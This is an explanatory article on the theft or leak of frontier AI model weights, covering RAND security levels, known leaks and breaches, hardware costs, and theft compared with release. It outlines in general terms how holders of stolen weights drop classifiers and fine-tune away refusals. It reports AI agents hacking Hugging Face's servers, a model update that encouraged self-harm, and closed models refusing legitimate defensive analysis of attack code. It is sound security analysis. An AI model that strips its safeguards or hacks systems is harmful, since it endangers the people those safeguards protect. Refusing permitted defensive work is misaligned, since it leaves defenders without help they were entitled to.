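# What would follow if a frontier AI model's weights were stolen or published

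## What model weights are, and what is known of their theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. They are stored in large files, and anyone with a complete copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download. Security researchers and governments worry about what would happen if the weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as any other of its time) left its developer's control. The consequences would depend largely on who obtained the weights and how far the model was ahead of those people could already download for free.

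A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In its simplest form, a layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the input list, y is the output list, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of further learned numbers called biases. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Training starts with random values of W and b and adjusts them, using a very large amount of text, to improve the predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" for both W and b, as most people do. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

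Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's 2024 figures include reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a trained model. Weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the training cost and needs only the computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might work out from the weights.

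A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Customers have hosted access, which means they send requests through a website or an API (a programming interface), and the provider's computers run the model and return the answers. The provider can read the requests and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Users run it on machines they choose, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

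Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Two Anthropic products from 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show how much can depend on these programs. The two have identical weights, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and went on general release, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Someone who copied the weights of either product would have the same model, without the classifiers.

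Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A law firm might use it to get a model to draft contracts in its house style. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can also weaken the safeguards the developer trained into them. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can check the examples first, but nobody can check what someone with a copy of the weights does.

### Four things that go by the name of theft

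The press uses "stealing a model" for at least four different kinds of event, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about what has already happened.

In the simplest case, an outsider who breaks in, or an employee who exceeds their permissions, copies the weights. The developer still has its model and may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it cannot shut the copy down.

Weights can also leak without anyone defeating the developer's security. The developer shares them with a research partner or customer, and someone there with lawful access passes them to people who aren't authorized to have them.

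Distillation means training a second model on a first model's answers to a very large number of questions, without taking the first model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic, quoted in Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, calls "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities". The second model has its own weights, and whoever makes it has to pay for the training and may capture only part of the original's ability. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because its study covers mimicry as well as copying.

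Abuse of a hosted account is the most common of the four and the easiest to stop. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic described misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance, and said it had disrupted the activity in each case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. No weights left the company; if the contractors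 had held a copy, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

Developers can also lose research know-how, a fifth kind of loss that matters for the OpenAI break-in described later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, covers the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. These techniques are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The techniques are also hard to guard because they are held in code, documents and people's heads, whereas a developer can confine weights to a few servers. But a stolen technique is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, while stolen weights are already trained.

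### RAND's five security levels

The security levels in the 2024 RAND study are the usual measure of how well a developer protects its weights. The study's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which the table condenses.

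| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money but real access |
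| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The promise gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers. An SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard state operations, and for SL5 RAND goes no further than a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to hold against most of the top-priority ones. "Most" is less comforting than it sounds, because the leading states can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent. Then the chance that at least one of ten gets through is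 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. (The one in ten is only an illustration, but RAND makes the general point itself.)

In announcing the study, RAND (2024) described the measures listed for each level as guidelines, not as part of a compliance regime. Placing a company at level 3 is a judgement about how its defences compare with RAND's list, not a certification.

### Where developers stand

The same announcement listed several measures for developers to take immediately, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running programmes against insider threats. None was in wide use in May 2024, and RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. OpenAI tightened its security over that period. The Ukrainian news site Babel, citing a Financial Times article of July 2025, reported that the company had fingerprint checks on some rooms,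 kept much of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, and sought to protect the weights by allowing nothing to connect to the internet without specific approval.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 on the RAND scale. Daily Sabah, which carried the Reuters version of the story, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and added that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the paper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

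By Gupta's account, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The blog commentary on the report points out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of how staff use its models does not yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computer clusters. In reply to the Financial Times, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights. OpenAI, according to the Greek site Newsit, replied that the security of its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which used AI.

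The claim that neither company could reliably keep out a determined state is well supported by a specialist on the record and, in Anthropic's case, by the company itself. Their exact rating is less certain, and it matters more than the phrase "at or just below" level 3 suggests. Gupta takes the rating to mean that current protections can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, but that follows only for a company that fully meets level 3. If Rosen is right, large criminal groups and disgruntled employees might still be able to steal the weights.

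Reaching level 4 or 5 would be expensive and could also slow the work of building models. The measures Rosen listed were isolation from outside networks, tighter control over suppliers and limits on employees' access. She also thought the companies would need help from the US government, including classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do far more than they were doing and should be made to do it.

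These defences also protect unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic has at least one model stronger than any it has released, called "Model 2", and has no plan to release it. A thief inside the company's systems might therefore steal a model that no customer has used.

### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. However, in 2024 RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

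Both can be true, because RAND was counting leaks. Its two cases are Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Someone posted Llama online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the Mistral model. Nobody broke into the developer's systems in either case. RAND presumably wrote "arguably" because it was unsure whether the Mistral model was among the best of its time. These cases show that weights can escape, but they are little evidence of how well a developer's security would hold against a break-in.

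If a thief posted a closed model online, people would find it, so the lack of any known case up to the end of 2025 is fairly strong evidence that none had happened. It is little evidence against theft by an intelligence service that keeps the copy to itself, because the public record would look roughly the same either way. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running state intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

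Several events of 2026 do not change the record of weight theft, although they might seem to. The contractors who used Mythos Preview took no weights. The Financial Times article of December assessed defences and did not find that anyone had stolen a model, as the Greek business site newmoney pointed out.

Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems in late July 2026 under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The Wall Street Journal and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) made the break-in public in September. According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, the researchers reached an employee's ChatGPT account and, through it, internal code that OpenAI kept on the code-hosting service GitHub. CBS News describes access to accounts but not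 to code, and neither outlet reports that the researchers reached any weights. OpenAI paid them $6,500 and said that it had fixed the flaws.

Code and weights are normally stored in different places. RAND's benchmark for level 2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, not on staff laptops, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and only level 2 on its know-how. The break-in therefore does not settle how hard OpenAI's weights would be to reach, but it does cast doubt on the attacker budgets in RAND's table. The researchers had a version of Anthropic's Claude that the company reserves for qualified security professionals. They failed over several sessions with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded once Opus 5 came out. By their own account, the OpenAI part took a few days of the AI's time and a few hours of theirs. The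 wider project, which also found flaws at Slack, Zoom and Meta, lasted two months and cost under $3,000 in AI usage. Leaving wages aside, that is within the budget RAND assumed in 2024 for a lone professional hacker, the type of attacker level 2 is meant to stop. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time. If AI makes skilled intrusion this cheap, a company could keep every level 3 measure in place and still face attackers RAND did not anticipate when it drew up the list.

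## What a holder of the weights can do that a customer cannot

Most of a provider's controls on misuse run on its own computers, so they don't apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain in the weights, until someone removes them.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine refusal training, filters and monitoring because each one sometimes fails. Someone who steals the weights has to get past only the refusal training.

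### The controls that end

The filters (or classifiers) that scan requests and answers run outside the model, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model with filters included can leave them switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation, may also be left behind, and if it is not, the holder can rewrite it.

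Identity checks, caps on the number of requests and bans end too, since a holder has no account.

A provider that keeps records can notice when many requests that look innocent individually add up to an attack plan, and can trace the plan to a customer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer whose weights are public cannot observe use, detect patterns of abuse or attribute misuse to anyone. Investigators therefore have no provider's logs to request after a crime. Providers can also put hidden marks in the text or images their models produce, so that others can recognise them as machine-made. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the marking step, and can often remove marks that the developer built into the weights.

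A developer cannot patch or withdraw copies of a model that other people hold. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but copies already downloaded keep working, as a stolen copy would.

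A responsible holder can still add controls. In a joint paper on open-weight models, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote that provider-run safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" and advised companies to set up their own filters, access limits and human oversight. A hospital or bank has good reasons to follow that advice, which a thief mostly lacks.

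The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese competitor Moonshot AI, gives some evidence of how much the developer's controls restrict a customer in practice. It reports results on 80 in-house programming tasks, including some on security. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused one task and "fell back" on 13, which appears to mean that the service gave them to a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten because of its cyber safeguard. These were benchmark tasks, not attacks, so the filters evidently catch a good deal of legitimate work. Someone running Fable 5's weights would have avoided the fallbacks, though perhaps not the refusal.

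Skilled customers can also get past a model's safeguards without having its weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who wrote inputs designed to do this succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. The gap between a customer and a holder is therefore narrower than a list of controls suggests. But a customer's failed attempts leave traces and may get the account closed, while a holder can keep trying in private.

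The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, because closed-model providers watch for such probing. A thief would have the same model that the developer is still selling, so inputs that fool the stolen copy would probably fool the hosted one too, unless a filter caught them. Any business that had built its customer service or email assistant on the hosted model would then be at risk.

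### How well trained-in refusals hold

Tse and colleagues describe safety training as "the only mitigation that continues to apply" after release, though they think it applies weakly. Research from the past two years supports that view.

A holder of the weights can quickly undo ordinary refusal training by training the model further. Casper and colleagues report that such training has consistently defeated even the best safeguards within dozens of steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than teach it to withhold that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning tends to obscure the knowledge without removing it.

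Other defences are meant to withstand tampering, and their inventors often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They do worse when others test them. The best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testing is a defence that survived several hundred steps, and the defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Part of the problem is how researchers measure durability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker chooses how long to train the model, and does so after the developer has finished the defence. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps shows only that the defence lasted that long. The study tracked six defences as training continued and found that they eroded. It also describes re-tests of two well-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, in which changing the random starting point or the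 training settings was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Casper and colleagues reckon that even a model able to resist thousands of steps might hold out for only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle. Tens of dollars would not go far with a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs a cluster of expensive chips just to load. Still, the added cost is small beside the cost of using such a model for any length of time. (Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer, at least in some subjects.)

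Refusals can be removed without making the model worse at other things. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, according to Help Net Security's summary, that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. This can happen by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. If so, removing refusals would increase dangerous ability most in the largest models, which are also the most worth stealing.

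Most people who download a model will never try any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive. Tse and colleagues think that at the frontier the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of expertise and computing power. But they add that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result, which ordinary users can then run without modifying anything.

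A group that could break into a frontier developer could presumably find someone who knows how to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, so the refusals would probably delay it only briefly. They would hinder unskilled people more, but only until a skilled person shares a copy of the model that no longer refuses.

### The hardware

A holder also has to run the model. The work falls to accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of a neural network. The weights normally have to fit in the accelerators' own memory, because fetching them from a disk for every token would be far too slow. That gives a lower limit on the number of chips:

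accelerators ≥ N × b / (8 × M)

N is the number of parameters, here meaning weights. Each takes b bits, so the model's size is N × b bits, which we divide by 8 to get bytes. M is the memory of one accelerator in bytes. We round the answer up because accelerators come in whole units.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026 and claims scores near those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits (half a byte) each, so its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory requires at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each (1,400 / 80 = 17.5).

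The real requirement is higher because the model is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the cloud company Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The extra size comes from the numbers the 4-bit format uses to scale the compressed weights, and from other parts of the model, such as the one that handles images. At that size, the formula gives 20 chips.

Hyperstack used 32 H100s, Nvidia chips first sold in 2022, because even 20 would not have worked. It followed a common method that gives each chip an equal slice of every layer, and Kimi K3's dimensions allow an even split among 16 or 32 chips but no number in between. With 16, each chip would have had to hold about 91 gibibytes, and an "80-gigabyte" H100 has about 79. The server was ready eleven minutes after launch, and Hyperstack paid $64 an hour at its own "spot" rate, a discount for capacity that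 it may take back at any time.

The memory left after loading the weights holds the model's working data for the text it is processing. Hyperstack says that its server offered Kimi K3's full context of about a million tokens, but according to the server's log, there was room for only about 140,000 tokens across all requests at once. That would be enough for one user with ordinary documents, but someone who wanted dozens of copies of the model to work through large programs would need more chips.

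Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. It uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for a given token. This makes it much faster than its size implies, but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may need different experts and all 896 have to be kept in memory.

Using fewer bits per parameter reduces the memory a model needs. At 16 bits, a common format for training, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 2.5 bits, it would take up about 875 gigabytes. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, compressed roughly that far, fits on a single machine with eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A thief who obtained the weights in a larger format could compress them too, usually with some loss of quality.

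### The price, and who could pay it

The cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, an H100 there now costs $4.50 an hour, an H200 $5.40 and a B300, a newer chip with far more memory, $9.50. The table applies those prices to several ways of running Kimi K3. The eight B300s are the smallest set-up in the official instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The last row follows Moonshot AI's advice, reported by the hosting company Northflank, to use 64 or more accelerators for a production service. That advice does not name a chip, so the B300 is an assumption.

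| Set-up | Accelerators | Per hour | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula's minimum, no working memory | 18 H100 | $81 | $58,320 |
| Hyperstack's working system | 32 H100 | $144 | $103,680 |
| Smallest set-up recommended for vLLM | 8 B300 | $76 | $54,720 |
| Version compressed to 2.5 bits | 8 H200 | $43 | $31,104 |
| Production service | 64 B300 | $608 | $437,760 |

These are list prices, and market prices vary a lot. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents have risen by 160 per cent this year. Chips can also be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described on-demand capacity as sold out across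 every type of GPU in early 2026.

An individual could afford to try the model. Five hours on eight B300s would cost $380 and a weekend about $3,650, but a month would cost more than most people could afford. Some hobbyists avoid renting. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions developers who report running the model on clusters of consumer graphics cards, but notes that it is still mainly for organisations with substantial equipment. For most individuals, the first obstacle would be getting a frontier model's weights, and the next would be setting up a cluster and passing any checks the cloud company makes on its customers.

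Money would hardly stop a criminal group from running the model, which could easily cost less than stealing it did. For its level 3, RAND assumes that such groups can spend up to $1 million on one operation, enough to rent the eight B300s for about 18 months.

A company could pay for the production service, at about $5.3 million a year, but would have trouble making money openly from a stolen model. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief could not match the original developer's prices because large providers run their chips more efficiently. He also suggests that developers could catch the seller by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then typing that phrase into the suspect's service. Using the model in-house would be safer for the company, though its employees would have to keep that use secret.

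Running a model for one user costs far more per token than running it for many. On a programming workload, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* measured nearly 4,000 tokens a second from each chip when many users shared the system. At the rates big cloud companies pay, that works out at 12 cents per million tokens. A thief who rented the eight B300s for $76 an hour to serve one user at 50 tokens a second would get 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $420 per million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because SemiAnalysis counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and assumes much cheaper chips. Even so, anyone who wanted a model for ordinary work would do better to buy access to one. A stolen copy is worth its running cost mainly to people who want to do things that a provider would block or notice, or who cannot get an account.

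A state could run the model at a scale the others could not. The formula gives the cost of one running copy, and a government using the model across its intelligence services or research institutes would need many. A thousand of the eight-chip machines would cost about $670 million a year at Nebius's list price, though a government that owned its chips could pay less. Its limit would be the number of chips it could spare from other work.

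### What the weights do not contain

With the weights alone, a thief can use and adjust the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it. That would also require the training data and training code, which even the developers of open-weight models usually withhold, as Tse and colleagues point out.

A thief could learn something about that process from the weights. Banerjee, like RAND, thinks a thief could learn the architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of the layers, but he expects "not much else". He allows for an exception if the developer had trained the model on the company's internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. One of his readers replied that even the architecture would be harder to recover from a bare list of numbers than from a file that describes its own layout, and that a thief might also work out some of the training data.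 Banerjee also remarks that an attacker who reached the weights had probably taken many of the research secrets on the way. That seems right as a warning about break-ins, but the attacker would have stolen those secrets separately rather than extracted them from the weights.

Running a model also requires software. Kimi K3 comes with instructions, and popular programs such as vLLM already support it, which is how Hyperstack got it running so quickly. Someone who stole a closed model but not its software would have to write that software or adapt existing programs without the developer's help. A capable engineering team could probably do this, but the price table doesn't include their wages.

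The thief would also lack the developer's harness, the program that lets a model search the web, run code and work through a long task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, general-purpose tools raise Kimi K3's score from 43.5 to 56.0 and Fable 5's from 53.3 to 63.0. But a thief could use someone else's harness. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on one programming test with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with a third-party one, and that on another test it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's harness. A model trained more closely around its developer's tools might lose more performance without them, but the harness looks like the easiest missing piece to replace.

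After a theft, the developer still has its staff, data and code and will go on to build a better model, which the thief will not have. The stolen copy stays as it was unless the thief can improve it. It also becomes less rare as free models catch up. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights are not worth much extra.

The earlier a thief takes a model's weights, the longer the thief has them before others can download something comparable. Suppose open-weight models match a new closed model nine months after its release. A theft on release day would then give the thief a nine-month advantage. A theft six months after release would give three months, and one three months before release would give twelve. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year in late 2025.

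Another reason unreleased models are the better target is that they could speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes this research five times faster inside the company that built it, a figure he invented for the example. A thief with enough researchers and chips could use a stolen copy for the same purpose, and so gain some of the model-building ability that the weights do not contain. The thief could benefit in this way before the copy went out of date.

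A stolen model also loses value only relative to newer models. A copy that can find a certain kind of software flaw today will still be able to find it in two years, and the thief can attach newer tools or fine-tune it in the meantime. The ability's usefulness will depend on whether anyone has fixed the flaws. A stolen model's age therefore matters much less to an attacker who needs it to work only once than to someone who needs to stay ahead of competitors.

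## Secret theft, published theft and deliberate release compared

The consequences of stealing or publishing a model's weights depend on how many people get a copy, who knows about it and what the developer did beforehand. In a secret theft, the thief keeps the weights or shares them with a few others. In a published theft, someone posts stolen weights where anyone can download them. In a deliberate release, the developer publishes the weights itself.

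| | Secret theft | Published theft | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | The thief, perhaps a few buyers or allies | Anyone who finds a copy and can run it | Anyone who can run it |
| Does the developer know? | Perhaps not for years | Almost certainly, once copies spread | Yes, it chose the date |
| Does the public know? | Only if the developer finds out and announces it | Yes | Yes |
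| Tests beforehand | Whatever the developer had finished by then | Whatever the developer had finished by then | Whatever the developer chose to do |
| Warning to defenders | None | None before the posting | As much as the developer chooses to give |
| Lawful use of the copies | None | Legally risky for companies and researchers | Yes, within the licence |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only by finding every copy | No, though websites can remove copies | No |

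A secret theft gives the model to the fewest people, but they may be very capable, since stealing weights from a well-defended company takes skill or inside access. It can also undermine plans that depend on the developer being the only holder of the weights. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. In a restricted release, it gives only selected companies access, so that they can fix their own flaws before attackers have anything similar. If a thief already has a copy, those companies have less time than they think, and they won't know to hurry because the theft is secret.

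A breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open-weight models for business customers, came close to a secret theft of weights, though apparently not those of a frontier model. The company suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that it first told customers it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, then confirmed in November that intruders had reached datasets and incomplete model weights. The models won't run if "incomplete" means that files are missing, but they will run, less well, if it means that training was unfinished. Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. If it was the earlier one, as UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* suggests, the company took about a month to report the exposure.

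Publication greatly increases the number of people who have the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes how someone could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and redistribute the result at scale, so that people without the skill to do this themselves could use it. Publication also makes the theft known to everyone, so the developer can warn its customers and software companies can start looking for the flaws that the model might find. But they would start no earlier than the day attackers got the model.

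A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has time to test the model, warn people whom the release might endanger and let a small group try it first. The most useful tests imitate what attackers will do after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

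Meta, however, published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A deliberate release with little testing may be about as risky as a published theft of the same model. Testing also has limits. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

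What a theft always takes away is the developer's chance to decide against publication. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available. (Keeping weights closed has costs too. The Singapore document warns that some closed models might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.)

Nobody can reliably undo a secret theft, a published theft or a deliberate release. Investigators could conceivably recover the weights only after a secret theft, by tracing the thief and seizing the copies, and even then they could hardly prove that there were no others.

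### The claim in the *International AI Safety Report*

In Box 3.1 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models, and would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage a legitimate developer to be careful. The short box does not separate secret theft from published theft, although that difference affects almost every part of the claim.

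The comparison with the risks of open-weight models is fair for a published theft, because people can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. Companies that build an open-weight model into their products also inherit its flaws, but this risk mostly doesn't apply to stolen weights because few companies would knowingly use them. Calling the risks "similar" also understates the danger in one respect, since Bengio and colleagues themselves say that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a thief would presumably take the best.

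A secret theft resembles an open release less closely than a published theft does. The safeguards are just as easy to remove, but far fewer people can misuse the model, and the harm depends almost entirely on who those people are.

The part about mitigations is true only in some cases. The report recommends leaving dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight models. If the developer of a closed model has done this too, a stolen copy keeps that protection. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A company that expects to run its own classifiers around a model has less reason to accept that loss, so a closed model might be less protected once stolen than a model that was always meant to be published. This is a guess based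 on incentives, and companies may differ in practice.

Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can also remove stolen weights, just as they can remove open-weight models that someone has modified for harm. Removal helps only if the stolen weights have been published, and it works mostly against casual users, because determined ones can get a copy elsewhere.

If a model is stolen after its launch, the developer has already tested it, although perhaps not in the altered form that the thief will use. A model stolen during development may not have been properly tested by anyone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals a very powerful model from an American developer and deploys it before proper safeguards exist, and people lose control of it. The scenario is a planning aid, not a forecast,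 but it describes a case in which there might be no mitigations at all.

The remaining part, about pressures on the holder, applies best to criminals. A company using a stolen model risks a lawsuit and a government risks exposure, so both have reason to use it quietly. When a stolen model is published, most of the people who download it are not the thief, and many have jobs and reputations to protect. The contrast with legitimate developers is also smaller than it looks, because the pressures on them affect whether they publish a model and how carefully they prepare, but don't restrain a criminal who downloads it afterwards.

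### Who could lawfully use stolen weights

Supporters of open-weight models often argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need it too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July 2026 letter to policymakers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

An incident that month gave the argument some support. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards stopped it from taking the attackers' code apart because the work looked like an attack. The company used open-weight models instead. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face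 breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

Hugging Face probably could not have used stolen weights in the same way. A company that ran them would risk a legal claim from the developer, and its lawyers, insurers or customers might object even if no court had ruled on the question. Academics would have similar worries, and could hardly publish their results without admitting that they had the model. Hosting companies, which run open-weight models for people without their own chips, would probably not offer the stolen model. Copyright law would do little to deter a criminal who was already planning fraud.

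A published theft could therefore give attackers nearly everything a deliberate release would, but give defenders and researchers much less. This is an inference from how companies and institutions usually behave, not an established finding.

There is some evidence that legal pressure can restrain publicly known users of a released model, though it may not restrain less visible ones. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the Heretic Free Software Project removed models derived from Llama from every repository it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice, even though Meta has published Llama models under a licence that permits a good deal of modification. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. AI-Radar's account is brief and the military case is only an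 allegation, so neither is strong evidence alone.

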